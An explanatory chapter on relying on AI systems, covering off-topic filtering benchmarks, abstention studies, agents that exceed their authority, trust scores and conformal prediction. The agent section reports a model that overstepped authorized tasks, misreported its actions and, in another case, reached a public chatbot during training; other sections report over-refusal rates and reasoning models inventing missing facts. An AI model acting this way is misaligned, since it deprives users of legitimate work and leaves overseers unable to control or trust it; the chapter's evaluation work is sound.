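1. They defined an off-topic message as one irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, and listed awkward cases, such as very short messages.
2. They had GPT-4o write more than 2 million pairs of a system prompt and a user message, about half of them off-topic.
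3. They trained a small classifier on some of these pairs to estimate the probability that a message is off-topic for its system prompt.

Because the classifier reads the description along with the message, a developer can use the same filter for a new product without retraining it.

On about 17,000 new synthetic pairs, the best trained filter caught 99 percent of the off-topic messages, and 99 percent of the messages it flagged were off-topic. A simpler method that measured each message's similarity to the system prompt caught only 42 percent. GPT-4o caught 97 percent when instructed to refuse off-topic messages. But GPT-4o also wrote the test pairs, and real users may phrase things differently. Off-topic messages are probably also much rarer in real use, so a larger share of the filter's flags would be wrong.

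In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can stay on topic without a separate filter. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each assistant received 50 valid questions in English, which three people had checked, and 3,351 off-topic exam questions. The researchers also reworded the off-topic questions to resemble valid ones. Here are the error rates in English for seven of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

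| Model | Valid questions refused | Off-topic questions accepted | Disguised off-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

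GPT-4o mini and Mistral did very well at refusing plain off-topic questions, but they also refused more than a quarter of valid questions. Lei and colleagues score each model by the harmonic mean of its acceptance rate for valid questions and its average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic questions. Mistral scored 80, the highest of the open models in their main comparison, and Qwen-3 (235B) scored 78. Qwen-3 wrongly refused only 1 percent of valid questions and accepted fewer than 1 percent of plain off-topic ones, but it lost points on the disguised ones. A company whose users have no reason to disguise their questions might reasonably prefer Qwen-3.

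The plain questions were probably easier to recognize than real off-topic requests would be, because a multiple-choice exam question looks nothing like a message to a bank. The off-topic requests in CLINC150 are more realistic.

Adding a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to focus on its system prompt, affected models very differently. Llama-3.3 went from accepting 30 percent of plain off-topic questions to accepting 2 percent, while still accepting almost as many valid ones. Gemma-3 (27B) went from refusing 26 percent of valid questions to refusing 63 percent. A developer therefore has to measure again how often the model accepts off-topic questions and refuses valid ones after changing even one sentence of the instructions.

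Newer filters can enforce longer policies. *Fence* (2026) describes one that checks both the user's question and the model's answer against the topic definition, which helps when an innocent question leads to an off-topic reply. In *BARRED* (2026), small models trained on synthetic examples judged compliance with custom policies more accurately than general language models. But *SafePyramid* (2026) found that filters designed to follow a written policy were competitive only on its simplest level, and failed badly when rules depended on one another. Real scopes often have such rules. For example, the law firm might allow questions about employment law only if they concern the staff of a building covered by the lease.

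*Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a university's assistant for questions about academic policy, reports that strict filters often refuse valid questions because they contain an out-of-scope term. The assistant's developers had the software search for related policies and suggest a permitted wording, but they had not yet tested how well this works with users.

### Questions with no right answer

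A model may be unable to answer a request even when the request is within its task. If a summarizer must report a lease's renewal date and the lease doesn't mention one, it should report that the date is missing. Researchers call this abstention, which also includes hedging, asking for the missing information, and answering "I don't know".

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 data sets into a test of more than 35,000 questions. It groups the reasons to abstain from answering into six kinds: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer depends on personal opinion, the user's meaning is unclear, or the background lacks a necessary fact. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. For three of the data sets, the researchers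 deleted everything before the final question in ordinary math and science problems.

One study tested 20 models and mainly measured how often each one abstained when it should have. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of the same model did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they came from, even on math. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning, but then invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so.

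A language model decided which answers counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels only 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The models are also old by now, but newer work has found the same effect of reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found it in open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. Training that penalized the extra reasoning improved abstention by 14.7 percent on average. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the study, but the people had an easier task. They saw examples first and only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable". *The Yes-Man Syndrome*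 (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction, and found that more reasoning also made OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models abstain less. The model that abstained most did so 39 percent of the time, mostly when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there.

Some recent models have the opposite fault and often abstain even when the correct answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic science, always with the option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. The model listed as ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63 percent of the questions when the correct answer was there and on 74 percent when it wasn't. The three Claude models abstained on 36 to 48 percent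 of the questions that had a correct option. But ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2 percent of those questions, and it chose a wrong option at least 89 percent of the time when the correct answer was missing.

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. A high abstention rate is thus poor evidence that a model can tell when no option is right. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the correct answer was available, which seems harsh, because a model that doesn't know an obscure fact about Arctic ice has good reason to abstain whether or not the correct answer is listed. Whether abstaining in both cases is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

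The law firm could use the same design by taking 100 leases with a renewal date, deleting that clause from a copy of each, and asking the model for the date in all 200. Any date the model gives for an edited lease is made up. If it abstains on an original, it has failed to read the lease, and the firm can't attribute that to missing knowledge because the date is in the text.

### Agents that exceed their authority

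An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by opening files, running programs or sending messages. It can act improperly even when the request is appropriate. If a firm asks an agent to summarize the leases in a folder and one file is locked, the agent might look for an employee's password to open it. A filter on requests would not catch this, because the request itself was appropriate.

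An agent's authorized scope is the set of actions that the user or developer has permitted for a task. It covers which files, tools and accounts the agent may use, and which steps it must ask about first. This scope is often narrower than what the software allows. Giving the agent read-only access to one folder can enforce part of it, but an agent with permission to send email can still send messages outside its authorized scope.

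To measure whether an agent stays within its scope, a tester can set tasks in a simulated office and compare the log of its actions with the permissions. Some tasks should be possible within the permissions, and others should be impossible without exceeding them. The tester then counts how often the agent oversteps on the second kind, and how often it stops or asks needlessly on the first. Long tasks need a very low error rate per action. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the scope and a task takes 200 actions (invented numbers, treating the actions as independent), the agent will overstep at least once in

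1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of tasks.

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It shelved the model in September after internal tests in which the model sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also didn't always report its actions accurately, so a tester should rely on logs rather than the agent's own account. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in scope. Off-topic filters involve a similar trade-off, but an agent's mistake may be impossible to undo.

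Outsiders can't tell how large the problem was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to take unauthorized actions in simulated cyberattack tests.

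Monitoring can catch an agent that oversteps during real work, but people also have to respond in time. Mint reports that on 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

### One request under two descriptions

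Whether a request falls outside the intended task depends on the system prompt as well as the request. Suppose a lawyer types, "The tenant in Unit 4 says her service charge is too high. Please draft a reply." If the system prompt reads "Summarize the commercial leases that users supply, and decline anything else", the request is out of scope, even though it concerns a lease and uses the same vocabulary as the summaries. A filter should let the same request through if the prompt reads "Help our lawyers with property work", because it is then in scope.

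The broad description is more convenient, but the firm has tested the model only on summaries, so it would be accepting other work on which it can at best predict that the model will succeed. With an even broader description, such as "Chat about anything", a filter would have nothing to reject. Chua and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for products with a well-defined task.

Even under the broad description, the model should ask for the lease and the amount of the charge before writing the whole reply, because the lawyer hasn't supplied them. If the model can also send email, the firm needs to add to the description whether the model may send the reply or only draft it.

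## Deciding how far to rely on the model

Hospital B has measured the classifier's performance on both tasks in its contract. The classifier got 364 of 400 images right, and it missed pneumonia in 8 of 40 women and 4 of 40 men who had it (these numbers are invented). These results aren't enough to tell whether the classifier meets the contract, but the manager still has to decide what to use it for.

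### Computing the trust score

For accuracy on a random sample, Bayes' rule is enough to calculate Shen's trust score, the probability of a pass given the evidence. Suppose the manager begins with a flat prior, which means that before the test she considers every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After 364 right answers and 36 wrong ones, the probability of each accuracy p is proportional to p³⁶⁴(1 − p)³⁶. The score is the share of the area under this curve that lies above 0.9:

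P(accuracy ≥ 0.9) ≈ 0.72

Shen recommends a pessimistic prior, and a different prior would change the score. If the manager's doubts carried the same weight as 40 earlier images, of which the model got only 34 right, the score would be about 0.64.

For the miss rates, a normal approximation is good enough. The measured difference is 10 points, its standard error is about 7.9 points, and the limit is 5, so

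P(difference ≤ 5 points) ≈ Φ((5 − 10)/7.9) ≈ 0.26

The classifier must meet both conditions to keep the contract, so the score for the whole contract is at most 0.26. If the conditions were independent, the score would be 0.72 × 0.26, or about 0.19. They may not be, because catching more of the ill people would raise accuracy and also change the difference, narrowing it if they were women and widening it if they were men.

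Averaging the two scores would give 0.49, which isn't the probability of anything the hospital cares about. If the hospital added a condition that the classifier was certain to meet, such as returning a result within a minute, the average would rise to 0.66, although the contract would be no easier to keep. A long contract can be hard to keep even when each condition is likely to hold. For example, ten independent conditions with a score of 0.95 each have only a 60 percent chance of all holding.

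These calculations assume that the radiologists' diagnoses are correct and that next year's patients will be similar to this year's. A manager who doubts either assumption should lower the score, though there is no formula for how much.

### How high the score must be

Shen says that trust scores should be combined with an analysis of risks and consequences to decide how much people should be involved. He gives no formula, but a simple one from decision theory shows how the stakes matter. Let G be the benefit of using a system that keeps the contract and L the harm of using one that breaks it, both compared with not using it. For a trust score s, using the system is worthwhile on average if sG is greater than (1 − s)L, which means

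s > L / (G + L)

If the harm from breaking the contract would be nine times the benefit of keeping it, the hospital needs a score of at least 0.9. A score of 0.26 would be enough only if the harm were less than about a third of the benefit. That might be true of a language model that suggests search terms to a lawyer, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds.

The formula treats every breach of the contract as equally bad, whether accuracy is 89.9 percent or 60 percent. The manager should therefore also ask how badly the classifier might fail. Given the results on the 400 images, the chance that its accuracy is below 85 percent is less than 1 in 1,000. The difference in miss rates is more worrying, because it is as likely to be above 15 percentage points as below 5.

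A low score can also come from a lack of data. Suppose hospital B found 384 ill patients of each sex. The score for that condition would fall to about 0.03 if the miss rates stayed at 20 and 10 percent, but rise to about 0.89 if they turned out to be 14 and 12 percent. Since the larger sample could change the decision, collecting it would probably help the hospital more than any further analysis of the 80 patients it has.

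### From refusal to full automation

The manager can choose an option between rejecting the classifier and letting it diagnose patients alone. Shen suggests the ten-level Sheridan-Verplanck scale for describing how much a system does without people.

| Level | How people and the system divide the work | Example at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People do everything | Radiologists read every image without the classifier |
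| 2–4 | The system offers all the options, a few of them or a single suggestion | A radiologist sees the suggested diagnosis and makes her own |
| 5 | The system acts if a person approves | The software files its report after a radiologist confirms it |
| 6 | The system acts unless a person stops it in time | The software files its report after an hour unless a radiologist objects |
| 7–9 | The system acts, and people may find out afterwards | The software files its report and sends radiologists a list, or keeps a log |
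| 10 | The system acts alone | The software sends patients home |

Shen gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter failed, and the plane crashed. The captain of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* left the computer's route and hit a reef. In some places, the law also limits how far people can rely on automation. Shen describes the EU's data protection rules as giving people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions.

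With a score of at most 0.26, hospital B should stay at level 1 for now. It can run the classifier in the background and compare its answers with the radiologists' diagnoses, which would produce the missing evidence without affecting patients.

The hospital could have radiologists read every image but start with the ones the classifier flags. If the classifier does miss more women with pneumonia, more of them will wait at the back of the queue, even though a person still makes every diagnosis. The hospital would therefore need to limit how long any image can wait.

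Sometimes the user can't choose the level of automation. Shen describes a developer who trusts a system to be accurate and fair, and releases it with a high level of automation. A user who has seen different evidence agrees that the system is accurate but doubts that it is fair. She would prefer less automation, but the product doesn't offer that option, so she doesn't use the product.

### A narrower contract

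The hospital could also rely on the classifier for fewer images. Suppose that 40 of the 400 images came from the hospital's portable scanner, and that the classifier got only 34 of those right, compared with 330 of the other 360. Leaving out the portable scanner's images would raise the accuracy score from 0.72 to about 0.84.

That figure is too optimistic if the manager noticed the portable scanner only because its results were bad, so she should test the narrower contract on new images. The change also doesn't address the miss rates. Using the classifier only for men would remove the comparison between men and women, but it would also deny women any benefit it brings, which was not the purpose of the condition.

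For the law firm, a narrower contract might cover only the rent and renewal date. Lawyers can check those two facts against the lease in a minute, but to check a whole summary for omissions they would have to read the entire lease.

### Handing uncertain cases to people

Another possibility is to let the classifier handle the images it is confident about and send the rest to radiologists. The accuracy-rejection curve shows what a given cut-off would have achieved on past cases. Conformal prediction chooses the cut-off by a rule that comes with a guarantee. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 98 percent:

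1. The developer sets aside n labeled images that the classifier didn't train on. Suppose there are 999 from hospital A.
2. For each image, she calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. She sorts the scores and takes the one in position 0.98 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here it is the 980th lowest, and suppose it is 0.8.
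4. For a new image, she includes every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.8, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95, the prediction set contains only "pneumonia". If it gives 0.7, the set contains both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the image goes to a radiologist.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 980 is therefore at least 98 percent, which is the guarantee. This holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier will return both answers for most images.

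The 98 percent is an average over all patients, including those whose images go to radiologists. A set with both answers is always right, so every failure is a set with one answer. If four-fifths of the images get a single answer, up to 2.5 percent of those answers can be wrong. The failures may fall mostly on ill patients. If a tenth of the patients have pneumonia, the guarantee could hold even if the sets left out the correct diagnosis for a fifth of those with pneumonia.

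The developer can deal with this by calibrating separately for each group, but she needs enough patients in each. For a 98 percent guarantee, the rule sets the cut-off at the 41st lowest score among the ill women. If there are only 40 of them, no cut-off can guarantee 98 percent. A 95 percent guarantee is possible, because the rule then uses the 39th lowest score.

### What shift does to the guarantee

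The argument about ranks fails at hospital B because the new image comes from a different source. Suppose that a quarter of A's images are dark, compared with half of B's, and that the cut-off leaves out the correct diagnosis for 5 percent of dark images and 1 percent of bright ones. It then fails for 2 percent of A's patients, as intended, but for 3 percent of B's, and nothing in the sets themselves would show the difference.

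Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to those of A's images that are common at B. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = P_B(x) / P_A(x)

so dark images get a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2 and bright ones 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. The developer then chooses the lowest cut-off q for which

total weight of images with scores up to q ≥ 0.98 × (total weight of all the images + weight of the new image)

In the example, this raises the cut-off until the sets fail for no more than 2 percent of B's patients. But the guarantee returns only under three conditions:

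- The chance of each diagnosis for a given image is the same at both hospitals. A winter rise in pneumonia breaks this condition and needs different weights.
- Every kind of image that occurs at B can also occur at A. No weight can make up for a kind of image that A never produces.
- The developer knows the weights. In practice she has to estimate them, and errors in the weights weaken the guarantee.

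She could estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two hospitals' images. But different scanners may make the images very easy to tell apart. Nearly all of A's images would then get a weight close to zero, and the cut-off would depend almost entirely on the few that didn't. If a new image had a very large weight of its own, the method would return both answers, which is safe but would still send the image to a radiologist.

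Hospital B can more simply calibrate on its own 400 labeled images, without weights. The cutoff under the rule is then the 393rd lowest score. The guarantee is an average over possible samples, and with one sample of this size the true figure will usually be between about 96 and 99 percent. The guarantee applies to patients like the current ones, so the hospital would have to recalibrate after a shift. It does not cover what the radiologists do with the images they receive.

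### Whether people correct the model

Every level below full automation assumes that people will notice some of the system's mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from wrong advice.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose a classifier is right 91 percent of the time, and a radiologist overrides 5 percent of its right answers. This lowers accuracy by about 4.6 points. Only 9 percent of the answers are wrong, so she has to correct just over half of those to make up the loss. If the classifier were right only 70 percent of the time, correcting about 12 percent of its mistakes would be enough. A radiologist who improves on a weak classifier can therefore lower the accuracy of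 a better one, even if she overrides right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

People may also behave differently when the inputs are unfamiliar to the model. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied this for covariate shift. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) studied it in three tasks, with 1,296 online workers in each. In two of the tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. The models for these tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were OOD. In the third task, people guessed a person's profession from a short biography, and the OOD biographies were shorter than those in training.

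Each participant judged ten familiar examples and ten out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Some saw the model's predictions while they worked and others didn't. The table gives the accuracy of people working without help and of the model on the same examples.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, OOD | Model, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
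| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar examples, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On out-of-distribution examples, the gap was generally smaller, but people with the model's help never did significantly better than the model alone, and they still did significantly worse in the task involving professions.

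In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model about 10 points less often on OOD examples, and in the pretrial task they also agreed less with its wrong predictions. At least part of the drop in agreement must have come from the model giving different answers for young defendants than people would, because the drop also appeared among people who never saw the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may recognize that the model is more likely to be wrong on OOD examples, but this could explain only the rest of the drop.

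The three groups that saw the predictions provide better evidence. In the pretrial task, agreement with the model fell significantly on OOD examples in all three groups, but in the reoffending task it did so in only one. For professions, people agreed with the model slightly more often on OOD examples, perhaps because the short biographies left them less sure of themselves. These experiments give some reason to think people resist a model's mistakes on unfamiliar data in some tasks, but not enough to count on it. The participants were not judges, and the researchers chose the age and length limits to maximize the drop in the model's accuracy.

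Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. This made people in the two defendant tasks more likely to call the help useful, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate or reduce their agreement with wrong predictions.

### Warnings and training

A warning on unfamiliar inputs might help more than an explanation. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, turned an OOD score into a confidence score and showed it to users of health software. They report that it helped people rely on high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones. Such a score is useful only if the model makes more mistakes when the score is low, which may not be true on images like hospital B's.

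Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, tested whether people respond differently to warnings about kinds of input a model never trained on. They had 130 online participants watch a model label pictures as cats or dogs. Each round lasted 18 seconds and showed 15 pictures, five of them with wrong labels and a yellow border that meant low confidence. The mistakes were all on cats and dogs for half the participants, and on animals absent from the training data, such as squirrels, for the other half. Participants lost 25 cents of their bonus for every picture that ended up with the wrong label.

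People who saw the model's mistakes on foreign animals felt they understood the model better, and they corrected its mistakes faster. But they corrected fewer of them, and were no more or less willing to rely on the model. The groups differed in more than the kind of warning, because only one had to sort three kinds of picture. Still, feeling that they understood the model better didn't guarantee that people would correct more of its mistakes.

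Studies of ordinary inputs have found similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI system's advice. People relied on the advice appropriately in 61.8 percent of decisions with the plainest version and 66.9 percent with the most detailed. The whole gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, and they did not get detectably better at catching wrong advice. When people overrode the system, they were more than twice as likely to add a mistake as to remove one. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study with 234 participants, an exercise in finding the system's faults did not produce appropriate reliance either.

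Asking staff whether they trust the classifier isn't enough to establish how far they rely on it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that people's attitudes and behavior often don't match. They cite a study in which people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than from humans, but changed their judgments about equally in response to both.

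If hospital B moves to a level where radiologists see the suggestions, it should therefore test the radiologists and the classifier together. It could have radiologists read a set of labeled images, including many that the classifier gets wrong, and show them the suggestions for a random half. The contract's limits would then apply to the final diagnoses. A radiologist who diagnoses most of the women the classifier misses would help the combined system meet the miss-rate condition, even if the classifier alone doesn't.

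### What should reopen the decision

An approval covers one system, used in one way on one population. The hospital should decide in advance which changes would cancel the approval, because staff who have come to depend on a tool will be reluctant to give it up.

The hospital has to decide again how far to rely on the model whenever the model, the cut-off or the software that prepares the images changes. Testing an updated model takes little work, because the hospital can run it on the 400 images it has already labeled. Suppose the update corrects 12 of the old mistakes and makes 18 new ones. It gets 358 right, only six fewer than before, but its accuracy score falls from 0.72 to about 0.34. The supplier must not have trained the model on these images. The hospital also shouldn't use them to choose among many versions, because the best-scoring version would have won partly by happening to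 suit those 400 patients.

The law firm has less control, because the developer may replace the model or change the software around it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users of general-purpose assistants trust the developer as well as the assistant. They think this trust is justified only if both are competent and their interests are aligned with the user's. They would look for evidence of this in the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside oversight. On this view, the firm should reconsider its decision if it learns, for example, that the developer has started taking payments for recommending certain insurers, even if the model's test scores haven't changed.

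Hospital B needs to decide again how far to rely on the classifier when a new population falls outside the contract or changes the mix of patients within it. This could happen if the hospital buys a scanner, starts to receive patients from a closed clinic or has an unusually bad flu season. It can keep using evidence that the change doesn't affect. If only the scanner is new, the classifier can keep its role on the old scanners while radiologists label a sample from the new one. The hospital also needs to decide separately on any new use of the output, such as sending patients home when the classifier was approved only to suggest diagnoses to radiologists.

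When a monitor raises an alarm, the hospital should first return to a lower level of automation and then investigate. Some alarms will be false, but reading every image for a few days does much less harm than missing pneumonia for a few days. A fresh random sample of labeled images can then show whether accuracy has fallen. Restoring the old level should require the same trust score as the original approval. A monitor that has stopped receiving labels, or a suitability filter that has begun to return "inconclusive", is also a reason to check.

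The approval should also expire, perhaps after a year, because a monitor without labels can't detect a change in how B's doctors diagnose pneumonia. After that, the classifier goes back to running in the background unless it has passed again on a new sample labeled by radiologists.
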